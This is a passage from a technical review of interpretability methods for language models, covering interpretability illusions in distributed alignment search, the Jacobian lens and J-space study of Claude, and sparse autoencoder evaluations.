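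Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. The illusion is harder to spot when the network also has a real pathway. In their example, the input $x$ produces the activation $(x, 0, x)$ and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, so the network copies $x$ through $h_3$. Replacing $h_3$ with its value from another input $x'$ changes the output to $x'$. Patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ has the same effect on the output but leaves $h_3$ unchanged.

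Makelov and colleagues then looked for the illusion in GPT-2 Small, on the task described earlier, where the text names Mary and John, repeats "John" and should end with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to avoid the repeated name. Copying the signal from a prompt with the two names in the other order should make the model answer "John". Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find two directions for the signal. One was in the hidden neurons of layer 8's MLP, which the earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and the other was in the residual stream after that layer.

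| What they patched | Preference for "Mary" removed | Answers changed to "John" |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, learned direction | 47% | 4% |
| MLP, only the part of it that the output matrix reads | 14% | 0.2% |
| MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 141% | 75% |
| Residual stream, only the part that the name-copying heads read | 128% | 63% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 124% | 55% |

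Preference is the difference between the two names' logits, so a value above 100% means the average preference has switched to "John". The MLP rows fit the two-coordinate example. The matrix that maps the 3,072 hidden neurons back to 768 dimensions has an output that doesn't depend on at least three quarters of the hidden space. Removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect this output eliminated most of the direction's effect, and copying the whole activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. In the residual stream, the effect remained in both checks. The learned direction there also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive.

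The direction in the MLP did not depend on memorised examples, because the test prompts used new names, objects and sentence templates. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect. They expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components that pass a signal through the residual stream. The MLP receives the signal, so some of its hidden activity will correlate with that signal, and its output matrix can write to almost any direction that later layers read.

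### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They argue that there is no reason for the variation in a layer to avoid the dimensions that the next matrix maps to zero, so a genuine representation will often lie partly in those dimensions.

They illustrate this with the three-coordinate network, where everyone agrees that $(0, 0, 1)$ is a genuine direction. The part of it that the output reads is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching from $x' = 5$ into $x = 1$ along this part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject a genuine direction. The result is too low because they leave the part at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length one, as a patch along a direction normally requires, the output is 5. But the supposedly illusory direction then gives 5 as well, so the test still can't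 distinguish the two. A network with a single output reads only one direction, so every candidate has the same readable part after rescaling. GPT-2's MLP writes to 768 dimensions, so the test has a better chance of distinguishing directions there.

They also question the size of the effect. The MLP direction changed only 4% of answers, compared with around 85% in their own work on a reasoning task, and they take this as a failure to find anything. They point out that the share of preference removed can exaggerate an effect, because lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes half of the preference. But the average preference for the right name in this experiment was about 33 to 1, and removing 47% of it lowers the odds to roughly 6 to 1. That is a substantial effect for one direction in one MLP, even if it rarely changes the answer.

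Wu and colleagues' criticism is stronger for the second set of experiments, on facts. Makelov and colleagues found directions in GPT-2 XL that make it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", and again the effect vanished without the ignored part. But they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only implement "return the other answer", and that there is no reason to expect it to work for other facts.

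A related result on editing facts doesn't depend on that training. ROME, an editing method, adds a rank-one matrix to an MLP's output weights. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues could closely match its edits with interventions on a single direction, and removing the ignored part made these interventions fail almost completely. This would explain why other researchers found that ROME works even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. A successful rank-one edit shows that the layer can carry a new fact to the output, but it doesn't show that the layer stored the old one.

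The remaining disagreement is partly about interpretation. A network that computes $x - x + x$ copies its input, and we could describe it as having one copy of $x$ or three, two of which cancel. The MLP in GPT-2 might likewise contain two representations of the name's position that normally cancel. If so, the patch reveals real structure by disturbing one of them. Makelov and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out, but they think it's unlikely because the effect also appears with random weights, and because the representations would have to cancel almost exactly in layer after layer. I think the random weights are the stronger argument.

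since an MLP with random weights can't have learned to make two representations cancel.

Both groups agree that the signal is in the residual stream. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got an accuracy of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8, compared with 4% in the MLP. They also found that many attention heads contribute to that one direction. No single head's output was enough to change any answers, and the two most important heads together reached less than 20%. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because every update to a position has to pass through it.

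### When a part does more than the whole

In the table for GPT-2, even the direction that passed the checks has an odd feature. Copying one direction of the residual stream removed 141% of the preference, while copying the entire activation removed 124%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that such excesses are common and explain where they come from. Write $\Delta = h' - h$ for the difference between the two activations, and suppose that a later layer reads $w \cdot h$. For any full set of perpendicular directions $v_i$,

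$$w \cdot \Delta = \sum_i (w \cdot v_i)(v_i \cdot \Delta)$$

so the effects of copying the parts add up to the effect of copying the whole. One part can exceed the whole only if the others push the output back. In the two-coordinate example, copying along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the output by +1, copying along $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ changes it by −1, and copying both changes nothing. In a real network the sum holds only approximately, because later layers are nonlinear.

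Most of the excess comes from how researchers train DAS. The usual objective, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding more confident answers, so training favours directions whose effect the rest of the activation would normally offset. In one test, a small Qwen model completed a film review with either "great" or "terrible". Copying a learned direction just before the output moved the log-odds three times as far as replacing the whole input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared, and they found the same in fourteen models. Inside the network, directions trained with the standard objective had effects at some places where copying the whole activation had no significant effect.

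They recommend using the whole activation as the reference for any learned direction, since copying it involves no training. A direction with a larger effect than the whole activation can still be right, because a network may contain parts that oppose each other, but the larger effect isn't stronger evidence for it. The birth-year experiment is less exposed to this problem because its objective was to match the source's decade, so overshooting would have raised the error.

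DAS can also connect two unrelated directions. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. They then add a neuron that records the subject's gender, but its output connects to nothing, so the model behaves exactly as before. A search could now falsely indicate that the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

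The arithmetic is easy to follow with two coordinates, one for gender (−1 for masculine, +1 for feminine) and one for number (−1 for singular, +1 for plural). "The man" is $(-1, -1)$ and "the woman" is $(1, -1)$. A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, so copying along the diagonal gives $(0, 0)$, which moves the number only halfway. A general linear map can read along one direction, $a$, and write along another, $b$, provided that $a \cdot b = 1$:

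$$\tilde h = h + (a \cdot \Delta)\, b$$

With $a = (1, 1)$ and $b = (0, 1)$, copying from "the woman" into "the man" gives $(-1, 1)$, and the verb becomes plural. Any direction that separates the inputs can combine in this way with any direction that steers the output. Sutter and colleagues report that DAS found such "parasite features" in pretrained models, for grammatical agreement and for two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

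Comparing the direction's effect with the effect of copying the whole activation would expose the error in the gender example, because copying the whole activation from "the woman" leaves the verb singular. The comparison would be less useful for a task that the model performs correctly by a method other than the proposed one. Copying the whole activation would then change the output too, so a false variable could have an effect of the same size.

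### What happens without linearity

If linear maps can already join unrelated directions, more flexible maps can do much worse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, replaced the rotation in DAS with an arbitrary reversible function. They proved that some such function will then align any algorithm for a task perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

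- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

The assumptions are fairly mild for language models. The proof relies on every input producing a distinct activation, which lets a flexible enough function identify the input, compute the value the algorithm's variable would have, and store that value in a separate coordinate. After the swap, the function can produce an activation that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires. The function works like a lookup table, and the network only has to supply a distinct activation for each input.

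The theorem doesn't establish whether gradient descent can find such a function, so Sutter and colleagues tested this. They used reversible neural networks as the maps and Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, on the same kind of sentence about two names. The maps reached near-perfect accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the largest model, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training. A linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own.

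In a second task, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of vectors match in the same way, with the vectors equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, the two intermediate comparisons, one for each pair, were much harder to find in the third layer than in earlier layers, which seems to be evidence about where the network makes them. With more flexible, nonlinear maps, the difference between layers vanished, and even an untrained network scored over 80%.

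For an algorithm that copies one of the input vectors, accuracy stayed around 50% with every type of map, probably because the maps were too small. More importantly, the near-perfect scores on sentences came from tests that reused the names in the training set, and accuracy was low when the names were different. Testing on new material therefore helps detect maps that memorise, but it didn't reveal the problem with the direction in GPT-2's MLP, which worked on new names and new sentence templates.

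These experiments show why linearity matters. Suppose the proposed algorithm uses the exclusive-or of two features, and a layer holds each feature on its own direction but holds their exclusive-or on no single direction. A nonlinear map could compute the exclusive-or itself and then swap it, so the search would succeed even though the network hadn't yet computed it. A linear map can only recombine the layer's existing directions, so success depends much more on what the earlier layers have computed.

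A linear search will miss variables that the network stores in a nonlinear form, and it is unclear how many there are. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly nonlinear way, but reports that no such variable was known in a pretrained large language model. The circles for weekdays don't count as nonlinear here, since each lies in a plane that a linear search with $k = 2$ can find. Linearity is therefore a reasonable working assumption for language models, though Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't give a formal reason for preferring it. In some of their experiments, even linear maps scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so these maps may have learned part of the task themselves.

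### Activations that no input produces

The patched activation $(0, 1)$ in the two-coordinate example never occurs on a real input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions usually produce activations like this. Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining one coordinate from a point on the edge with the other coordinate from another edge point can give a point $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre, outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues found such shifts with three common methods: adding average differences, replacing activations with sparse-autoencoder reconstructions, and DAS.

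Leaving the natural range is often harmless. If the later layers ignore the dimensions in which the patched activation is unusual, nothing changes. The danger is that it switches on something that is normally silent. Grant and colleagues construct a layer that assigns an input to class A if any of three ReLU units is active. One unit computes

$$\text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

and is 0 for every natural input. They then add the average difference between the classes, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, to the class-B activation $(0, 0, 1, 0)$. The layer now chooses class A, as a successful intervention should, but only because the silent unit has become active. On their other class-B example, the same vector works through a unit that real class-A inputs also use. Accuracy alone would count both as successes.

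Such a change can also stay hidden in most contexts. In an extended version of the example, the output usually looks right, but when another signal that would normally be too weak to matter is present, the active unit makes the network choose a third class. Finding every such case would require testing all possible contexts.

The remedy they propose is to keep patched activations close to natural ones. For each patch, they collect real inputs on which the algorithm's variables have the values that the patch is supposed to produce, and average their activations to get a target, $h_{\text{CL}}$ (for "counterfactual latent"). They then add a penalty to the DAS objective:

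$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DAS}} + \varepsilon \left( \frac{1}{2}\|\tilde h - h_{\text{CL}}\|^2 - \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\tilde h \cdot h_{\text{CL}}}{\|\tilde h\|\,\|h_{\text{CL}}\|} \right)$$

The penalty falls as the patched activation gets closer to the target and points in a more similar direction. In a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama, a small penalty reduced the gap between patched and natural activations without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task with ten classes, a version that used only the penalty, applied within the learned subspaces, cut the gap from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. This version also did better when directions learned on one group of classes were tested on another. Across these runs, the size of the gap in training accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy on the new classes.

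A patched activation can be natural and still be the wrong one. In the gender example, the patched activation $(-1, 1)$ is what "the men" would produce. The penalty should still help there, because its target would be the average for sentences about a woman, $(1, -1)$, which is far from the patched activation. But this requires enough real inputs with the right combination of values, and those values are described in terms of an algorithm that may be wrong.

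The penalty also treats harmless and harmful departures alike, and Grant and colleagues say they have no reliable way to tell the two apart. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) addresses this problem. It establishes which interventions are harmful in cases where the answer is known, then scores detection methods against those answers.

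## How much of the model's work the readable part does

A search for causal directions looks for one variable at a time. Researchers can also split the whole activation into a part that people can read and a remainder,

$$h = h_{\text{read}} + h_{\text{rest}}$$

and then change or remove each part to see what the model loses. If readable features carry the computation, the model should fail without the readable part and lose little without the remainder. In Anthropic's Claude models, the result depends heavily on the task.

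### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

The largest experiment of this kind is Anthropic's July 2026 study of Claude, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that a small selection of the brain's contents becomes available to many processes at once. The readable part consists of directions tied to words. The logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix directly to earlier activations, works badly far from the output because it ignores what the layers in between do. The Jacobian lens instead estimates those layers' average effect.

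Suppose we add a small vector $\delta$ to the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The final activation at a later position $t'$ then changes by approximately $\delta$ times a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian. The researchers averaged this matrix over pairs of positions and over 1,000 prompts resembling pretraining text:

$$J_\ell = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x}\, \sum_{t \le t'} \frac{\partial h_L(x, t')}{\partial h_\ell(x, t)}$$

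Here $x$ runs over the prompts, $L$ is the last layer and $N$ is the number of terms in the sum.

If $\gamma_y$ is the output vector of word $y$, the average effect of $\delta$ on that word's score is

$$\gamma_y \cdot (J_\ell\, \delta) = v_y \cdot \delta, \qquad v_y = J_\ell^\top \gamma_y$$

Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction $v_y$ at each layer, called its lens vector. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

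The averaging is meant to separate what an activation makes the model more likely to say in general from its effect in one context. When the model is asked how many legs a spider has, pushing the activation along the "spider" direction may raise the score of "8". Averaged over a thousand unrelated texts, that effect should mostly disappear, while the effect on the word "spider" remains.

There are more words than dimensions, so many different combinations of lens vectors add up to the same activation. To get a definite answer, the researchers allow only a few vectors, and only with positive weights:

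$$h_J = \sum_{y \in S} c_y\, v_y, \qquad |S| \le k, \quad c_y \ge 0$$

An approximate search selects the words $S$ and weights $c_y$ to bring $h_J$ as close as possible to $h$. The J-space is the set of all such combinations. Usually $k$ is at most 25, about the number of lens vectors active above chance at a typical position in the middle layers.

The J-space is sparse in the same way as the 10,000 features packed into 1,000 dimensions in the first section, but it is not a low-dimensional subspace. In the middle layers, the lens vectors together span most of the residual stream, so without the limit on $k$ there would be little or no remainder. A list of 25 words and weights describes the readable part of one activation, but the words change from position to position, and no fixed set of 25 directions would describe a whole text. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are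 mostly noise.

### Swapping each part of a concept

To compare the two parts, the researchers built a vector for each concept. They recorded the activation just before Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Tell me about" the concept, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They then used 16 lens vectors to split each concept's vector into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held a median of only 6–7% of the variance.

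In the test, the model silently picks an item from a category, such as a sport, and then names it. Before it answers, the researchers replace the chosen item with another, such as soccer with rugby, using either the lens vectors or one part of the concept vectors. They count how often the new item reaches the model's top five outputs.

They ran a similar test on reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out "spider" without reading or writing the word. When they swapped the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. For 90 such prompts, they also built a probe for the unstated step from other prompts that imply it. They split the probe into a part made from 25 lens vectors, which typically accounted for 10–15% of its variance, and the remainder. They then counted how often swapping each part made the new answer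 the model's first choice.

| What they swapped | Naming an item | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space values clamped | 0% | 6% |

The last row controls for indirect effects. A change to the remainder might cause later layers to write the concept back into the J-space, which might then produce the answer. To test this, the researchers clamped the relevant J-space values to those from the original run at every position and layer. Most of the remainder's effect disappeared, which suggests that the remainder had been acting through the J-space.

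For naming an item, however, both the swap and the clamp are weaker evidence than they appear. Lens vectors are defined as the directions that raise the scores of particular words, so we would expect them to change which word the model says, as the researchers acknowledge. The researchers also rescaled the swaps to equal size, whereas in the original concept vectors the remainder is nearly four times as long as the J-space part ($\sqrt{93.5/6.5} \approx 3.8$). The 59% and 5% therefore don't show how much each part contributes at its natural size.

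The clamp has a different problem. In the last few layers, a word's lens vector is almost the same as its output vector. If the clamp covers those layers, holding the value along the lens vector fixed also holds the word's score nearly fixed, regardless of how the change reached it, so a result close to 0% is almost guaranteed.

The two-step test avoids this because the clamp is on "China" and the answer is "Beijing", so the fall from 28% to 6% is the more informative one. It is good evidence that this kind of reasoning passes through a small readable part of the activation, though not always, since even the lens vectors changed the answer in only 60% of cases.

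*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Nanda wrote at Anthropic's request, considers whether the model might instead combine a general direction for Frenchness with "capital city" to get "Paris", without a separate step for "France". Swapping "France" would then work only because it also swaps part of "Paris", and swapping the intermediate step ("France") should take effect at about the same depth in the network as swapping the answer ("Paris"). In Claude, however, swapping the intermediate step took effect about 17% earlier. Nanda finds this convincing, and reports replicating the study's core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, though the two swaps worked about equally well on some of the Qwen prompts.

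### How a small part can have a large effect

A part with so little variance can matter so much because a direction contributes its variance times its squared reading weight, as described in the first section. The Anthropic researchers measured how strongly the next MLP responds to a direction relative to random directions of the same length. In the middle layers, this ratio rose to about 10 for lens vectors but stayed near 1 for the output directions of individual neurons.

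Suppose the J-space part has 6.5% of the variance and a gain of 10, and the rest has a gain of 1. The J-space part's share of the variance in what the MLP receives would be

$$\frac{6.5 \times 10^2}{6.5 \times 10^2 + 93.5 \times 1^2} \approx 87\%$$

This is only an illustration, because the researchers fed each direction to the MLP without the rest of the activation, and the MLP's response isn't linear. The test is also somewhat circular, since the derivatives that define the lens vectors pass through the same MLPs, which would favour directions that those MLPs amplify. But we would expect a gain this large if later layers depend on a low-variance part of the activation.

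A stronger claim is that the model depends on the readable part for many purposes. The researchers tested this by replacing one item's lens vector with another's, for example France's with China's, and using the same swap for questions about the country's capital, language, continent and so on. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the correct answer for the new item ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. The swap worked best for countries and badly for number words, whose lens vectors were only weakly present before the swap. The model may represent small numbers in some other way.

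### Tasks that bypass the readable part

A concept can be present in the J-space without affecting what the model does. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages, each in a language that the passage didn't name, and swapped the lens vector for that language with the vector for another language. When asked what language a Spanish passage was in, the model answered "French". When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. "Spanish" appeared in the lens readout about equally often in all these tasks, so the readout alone could not show in which tasks the model used the concept.

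In another experiment, which returned to the line-breaking task, the character count appeared in the J-space only when the model needed to report it. While the model was just continuing the text, number words were practically absent from the readout, and a swap that changed every count in the forties to one in the sixties didn't move the line break. When asked for the count, the model answered 46, and the same swap changed its answer to 65. When asked for the first letter of the count, it answered "F", and the swap changed this to "S".

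This fits well with the six-dimensional curve for counting characters that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. If Sonnet 4.5 works in a similar way, it has one representation of the count for breaking lines and another for talking about the count. Someone who explained line breaks by the number words would have found a causally effective variable but used it to explain the wrong behaviour.

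### Removing it

Swaps test one concept at a time. To see what the model needs the J-space for in general, the researchers ablated it by removing the activation's component along each of the ten most active lens vectors at each position. The ablation was light, medium or heavy, depending on the range of layers it covered. The researchers spared the vectors for the ten words the model was most likely to output next, so that the ablation would affect the model's reasoning more than its choice of output.

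On two-step questions, accuracy fell from near-perfect to near zero under the heaviest ablation. On ordinary text, the model's predictions changed much less. The researchers then tried fourteen tasks, which divided fairly sharply:

| Scores stayed near the original | Scores fell well below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Two-step questions |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Free-answer trivia |
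| Classifying sentiment | Completing analogies |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Decoding a simple cipher |
| Picking the odd one out | Translating, summarising and writing sonnets |

Anthropic describes the J-space as "not involved in most of what a language model does" and includes recalling simple facts among the abilities that survive without it. In the tasks, however, the model could still choose the right fact from a list but was much worse at producing one, which suggests that recall survives only for some ways of asking.

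The tasks might therefore divide partly by whether the model has to recognise an answer or produce one. In the left-hand column, the answer is in the prompt or comes from a short list of options, while most tasks on the right require the model to come up with its own words. The ablation spared only the likely next words, so it could have removed words the model was preparing to use later. But this can't fully explain the division, because on grade-school maths problems the ablated model did better when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer immediately, even though that took far more words. The researchers' explanation is that writing out the working keeps the intermediate results in the text instead of inside the model.

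The ablation also shows why average performance is a poor test of whether a description leaves out something important. Removing the J-space changes comparatively few predictions on ordinary text, so someone who looked only at the average could conclude that the J-space hardly matters. The performance that researchers report for models rebuilt from rank-one pieces of the weights could mislead in the same way.

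### What remains outside

Most of the variation in Claude's activations lies outside the J-space. With about 25 lens vectors, the J-space never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions did. Only a small fraction of sparse-autoencoder features lined up with it, and the rest mostly concerned syntax and other low-level details. Variance doesn't measure how important this remainder is, but the model stayed fluent after the ablation, which suggests that much of its language processing happens outside the J-space.

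The remainder may also contain information we would like to read. "The doctor treated the nurse" and "the nurse treated the doctor" involve the same concepts and differ only in who did what. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference shows up in the J-space of three open models (Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT). They fitted linear probes to decide whether a person in a sentence was acting or being acted on, and tested them on pairs of people that were not in the training data.

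The probes were right 95–98% of the time on the remainder but only 57–59% of the time on the J-space part, with chance at 50%. They did better on a random subspace of the same rank, so the J-space's low rank can't explain their low accuracy on it. Steering along a direction for the role changed which person two of the models named, but this effect depended no more on the actual roles than the effect of steering along control directions did. Ablating the ten most active lens vectors caused damage specific to the model's grasp of roles only in Gemma-3-27B-IT.

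High accuracy from the remainder doesn't prove that the models use that information, and the result may not carry over to Claude. Still, a monitor that reads only the J-space would have trouble telling "the model plans to deceive the user" from "the user plans to deceive the model", even when the activation encodes who plans to deceive whom.

Some of what lies outside the J-space may be there because the lens is crude. It can find only concepts that correspond to a single token, and Nanda notes that a model which splits "22" into two digits probably still has a direction for twenty-two. Nanda accepts that models keep intermediate results in some kind of working memory, but regards the J-space as an approximation to it and is less convinced by the study's finer claims about its structure. If the J-space is an approximation, ablating along lens vectors would remove only part of each concept,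 along with some things that don't belong to it.

Two theoretical papers support this view of the lens. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) argues that the lens mixes readouts of words that are about to appear with readouts of a sparse set of concepts, and that derivatives at the remaining positions act as noise. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) measures how well directions persist across layers, positions and contexts in open models. Lens directions consistently did better than random ones, but principal components also did surprisingly well, and in Qwen3-14B they matched the lens after the fifth direction.

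### What sparse autoencoders leave out

A sparse autoencoder makes a similar split with a dictionary that it learns from the activations instead of taking from the vocabulary. If $\hat h$ is its reconstruction of an activation, the reconstruction error is whatever is left:

$$e = h - \hat h$$

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) showed in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that the error $e$ can be partly predicted from the original activation $h$, so it isn't just random noise that we could ignore. For hundreds of autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error, $e \approx B h$. On activations not used to fit $B$, it explained between 15% and 72% of the error, and about half is a fair summary. A similar linear fit explained 70–95% of the variation in the error's size.

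We would expect a result like this if the dictionary lacked entries for some region of activation space. If it misses a subspace completely and reconstructs the rest perfectly, the error is the part of $h$ in that subspace, which is a fixed linear function of $h$. A larger dictionary should reduce this kind of error by learning the missing features, and in these experiments it did.

In the middle layers, at a fixed number of active entries, the share of variance that neither the autoencoder nor $B$ could explain stayed roughly the same as dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on this remaining, nonlinear part of the error, reconstruction was worse and the features were harder to interpret than for the linear part. Both parts damaged the model's predictions in proportion to their size, so the model does depend on the nonlinear part. Better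 methods of choosing dictionary entries barely reduced the nonlinear error, while using autoencoder outputs from earlier layers reduced it more.

Autoencoders' errors are less strange than earlier evidence suggested. Replacing an activation with its reconstruction damages predictions more than adding random noise of the same size, which looked like a sign that autoencoders miss exactly what matters most. But Engels and colleagues report later work that found no such difference when the comparison was a step towards another real activation instead of a random direction.

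The work described above dates from 2024, when researchers mainly asked how much autoencoders missed. Since then, the share of variance explained has come to look unreliable, partly because, as Delisle and Tan found, a few massive activations can inflate it. More recently, researchers have asked whether the features in the readable part are the model's own.

### Features known to exist

We can answer this directly only when we know the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial activations by adding up an average of 20 features from a list of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. They trained four kinds of autoencoder with the correct dictionary size and number of active entries.

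In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, those three explained about 67% of the variance and recovered almost none of the true features, while TopK recovered 99.9%.

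The 7–9% figure weights every feature equally, including some that appear about once in 300,000 examples. The autoencoders recovered almost exclusively the most common features. By our calculation from the distribution Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 7–9% account for 50–59% of all feature occurrences. The result is therefore less of a failure than it seems from the 7–9% alone, but this kind of autoencoder would be a bad way to look for a rare and dangerous feature.

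The artificial data is also harder than real data in one respect. When $k$ features of equal strength are active in $d$ dimensions, the interference with any other feature has a typical size of about $\sqrt{k/d}$. This is 0.45 for the artificial data, but would be 0.26 for an autoencoder with 160 active entries on the 2,304-dimensional activations of Gemma-2-2B. The three failures with equally common features still count, because TopK's success there shows that the features were recoverable. In any case, the test establishes Korznikov and colleagues' main point, that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features.

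### Random baselines

For real language models, where the true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose training they restricted. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines which entries are active, and a decoder, which stores a direction for each entry. One baseline freezes the decoder at random directions, and another freezes the encoder at random values. A "soft-frozen" baseline lets the decoder's directions change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

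These are the results for one type of autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| | Variance explained | Interpretability | Finding a concept in one feature | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | – | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Interpretability is how accurately a language model predicts where a feature is active from a description of that feature. The third column is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most relevant feature. The last column measures whether changing features can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others.

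On each of the last three measures, at least one baseline comes within 0.03 of the trained autoencoder. The soft-frozen decoder is that close on interpretability and editing, and the frozen decoder on finding concepts. But the frozen decoder does much worse on editing, so no single baseline comes close to the trained autoencoder on all three.

"Random" also overstates how little the soft-frozen baseline can learn. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. If $r$ is the random starting direction and $f$ is a real feature perpendicular to it, the decoder can move to

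$$0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the real feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a feature lying within reach of any starting direction is practically zero, but their calculation requires a similarity of 0.8. At 0.6, every feature is within reach. Each baseline also trains whichever half of the autoencoder isn't frozen.

They partly answer this objection in a follow-up. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3 with a perpendicular feature, the score for editing facts fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the score for finding concepts from 0.66 to 0.64. Those scores therefore depend only weakly on how well the directions match anything in the model. The editing score is a particularly crude measure. It averages success at changing the chosen fact with success at leaving others alone, so an edit that did nothing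 would presumably score about 0.5. At layer 19 of the same model, every autoencoder, trained or frozen, had an editing score between 0.49 and 0.51.

The repeated runs support autoencoders more strongly. Over three random seeds and several layers and models, fully trained autoencoders did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for finding concepts and 20 of 30 for editing. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and suggest that a new autoencoder that clearly beat the baselines would be better evidence of real features. They didn't test transcoders, which have a further problem because they may compute a layer's output differently from the layer itself.

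### Features that reconstruct well and do little

If an autoencoder can reconstruct well without the right features, good reconstruction should also appear earlier in training than stable features do. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, training on 5 million tokens made reconstruction only modestly worse, but only 2% of the features closely matched those of the larger run. With 50 million tokens, reconstruction was nearly the same and 29% of the features matched. More data therefore makes features more reproducible long after reconstruction has stopped improving much. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that vary between runs tend to contribute little to the model's predictions, so a low match rate exaggerates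 how much of the useful description is arbitrary.

A dictionary entry may have the right direction and still not respond to the feature it was matched with. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) studied a small network that stored 22 features in eight dimensions, some of them as opposite pairs. Suppose one feature lies along $w$ and its partner along $-w$. Researchers often ignore the sign when they match features with dictionary entries, so an entry along $w$ counts as a match for both. But an entry is active only for positive values, so the entry along $w$ never responds to the partner. Ablating it therefore has no effect when the partner is present, although subtracting its direction would steer the network towards the partner.

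In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of the 22 matched features were inert in this sense, and in a poor one 17 were. A similar problem appeared in a published autoencoder for GPT-2 Small, where one matched feature was inert. But only seven of the 83 concepts that Bal tried had a match, which is too few to estimate how common the problem is in language models. Checking the sign, and whether the entry is active when its concept is present, would catch the opposite-pair cases.

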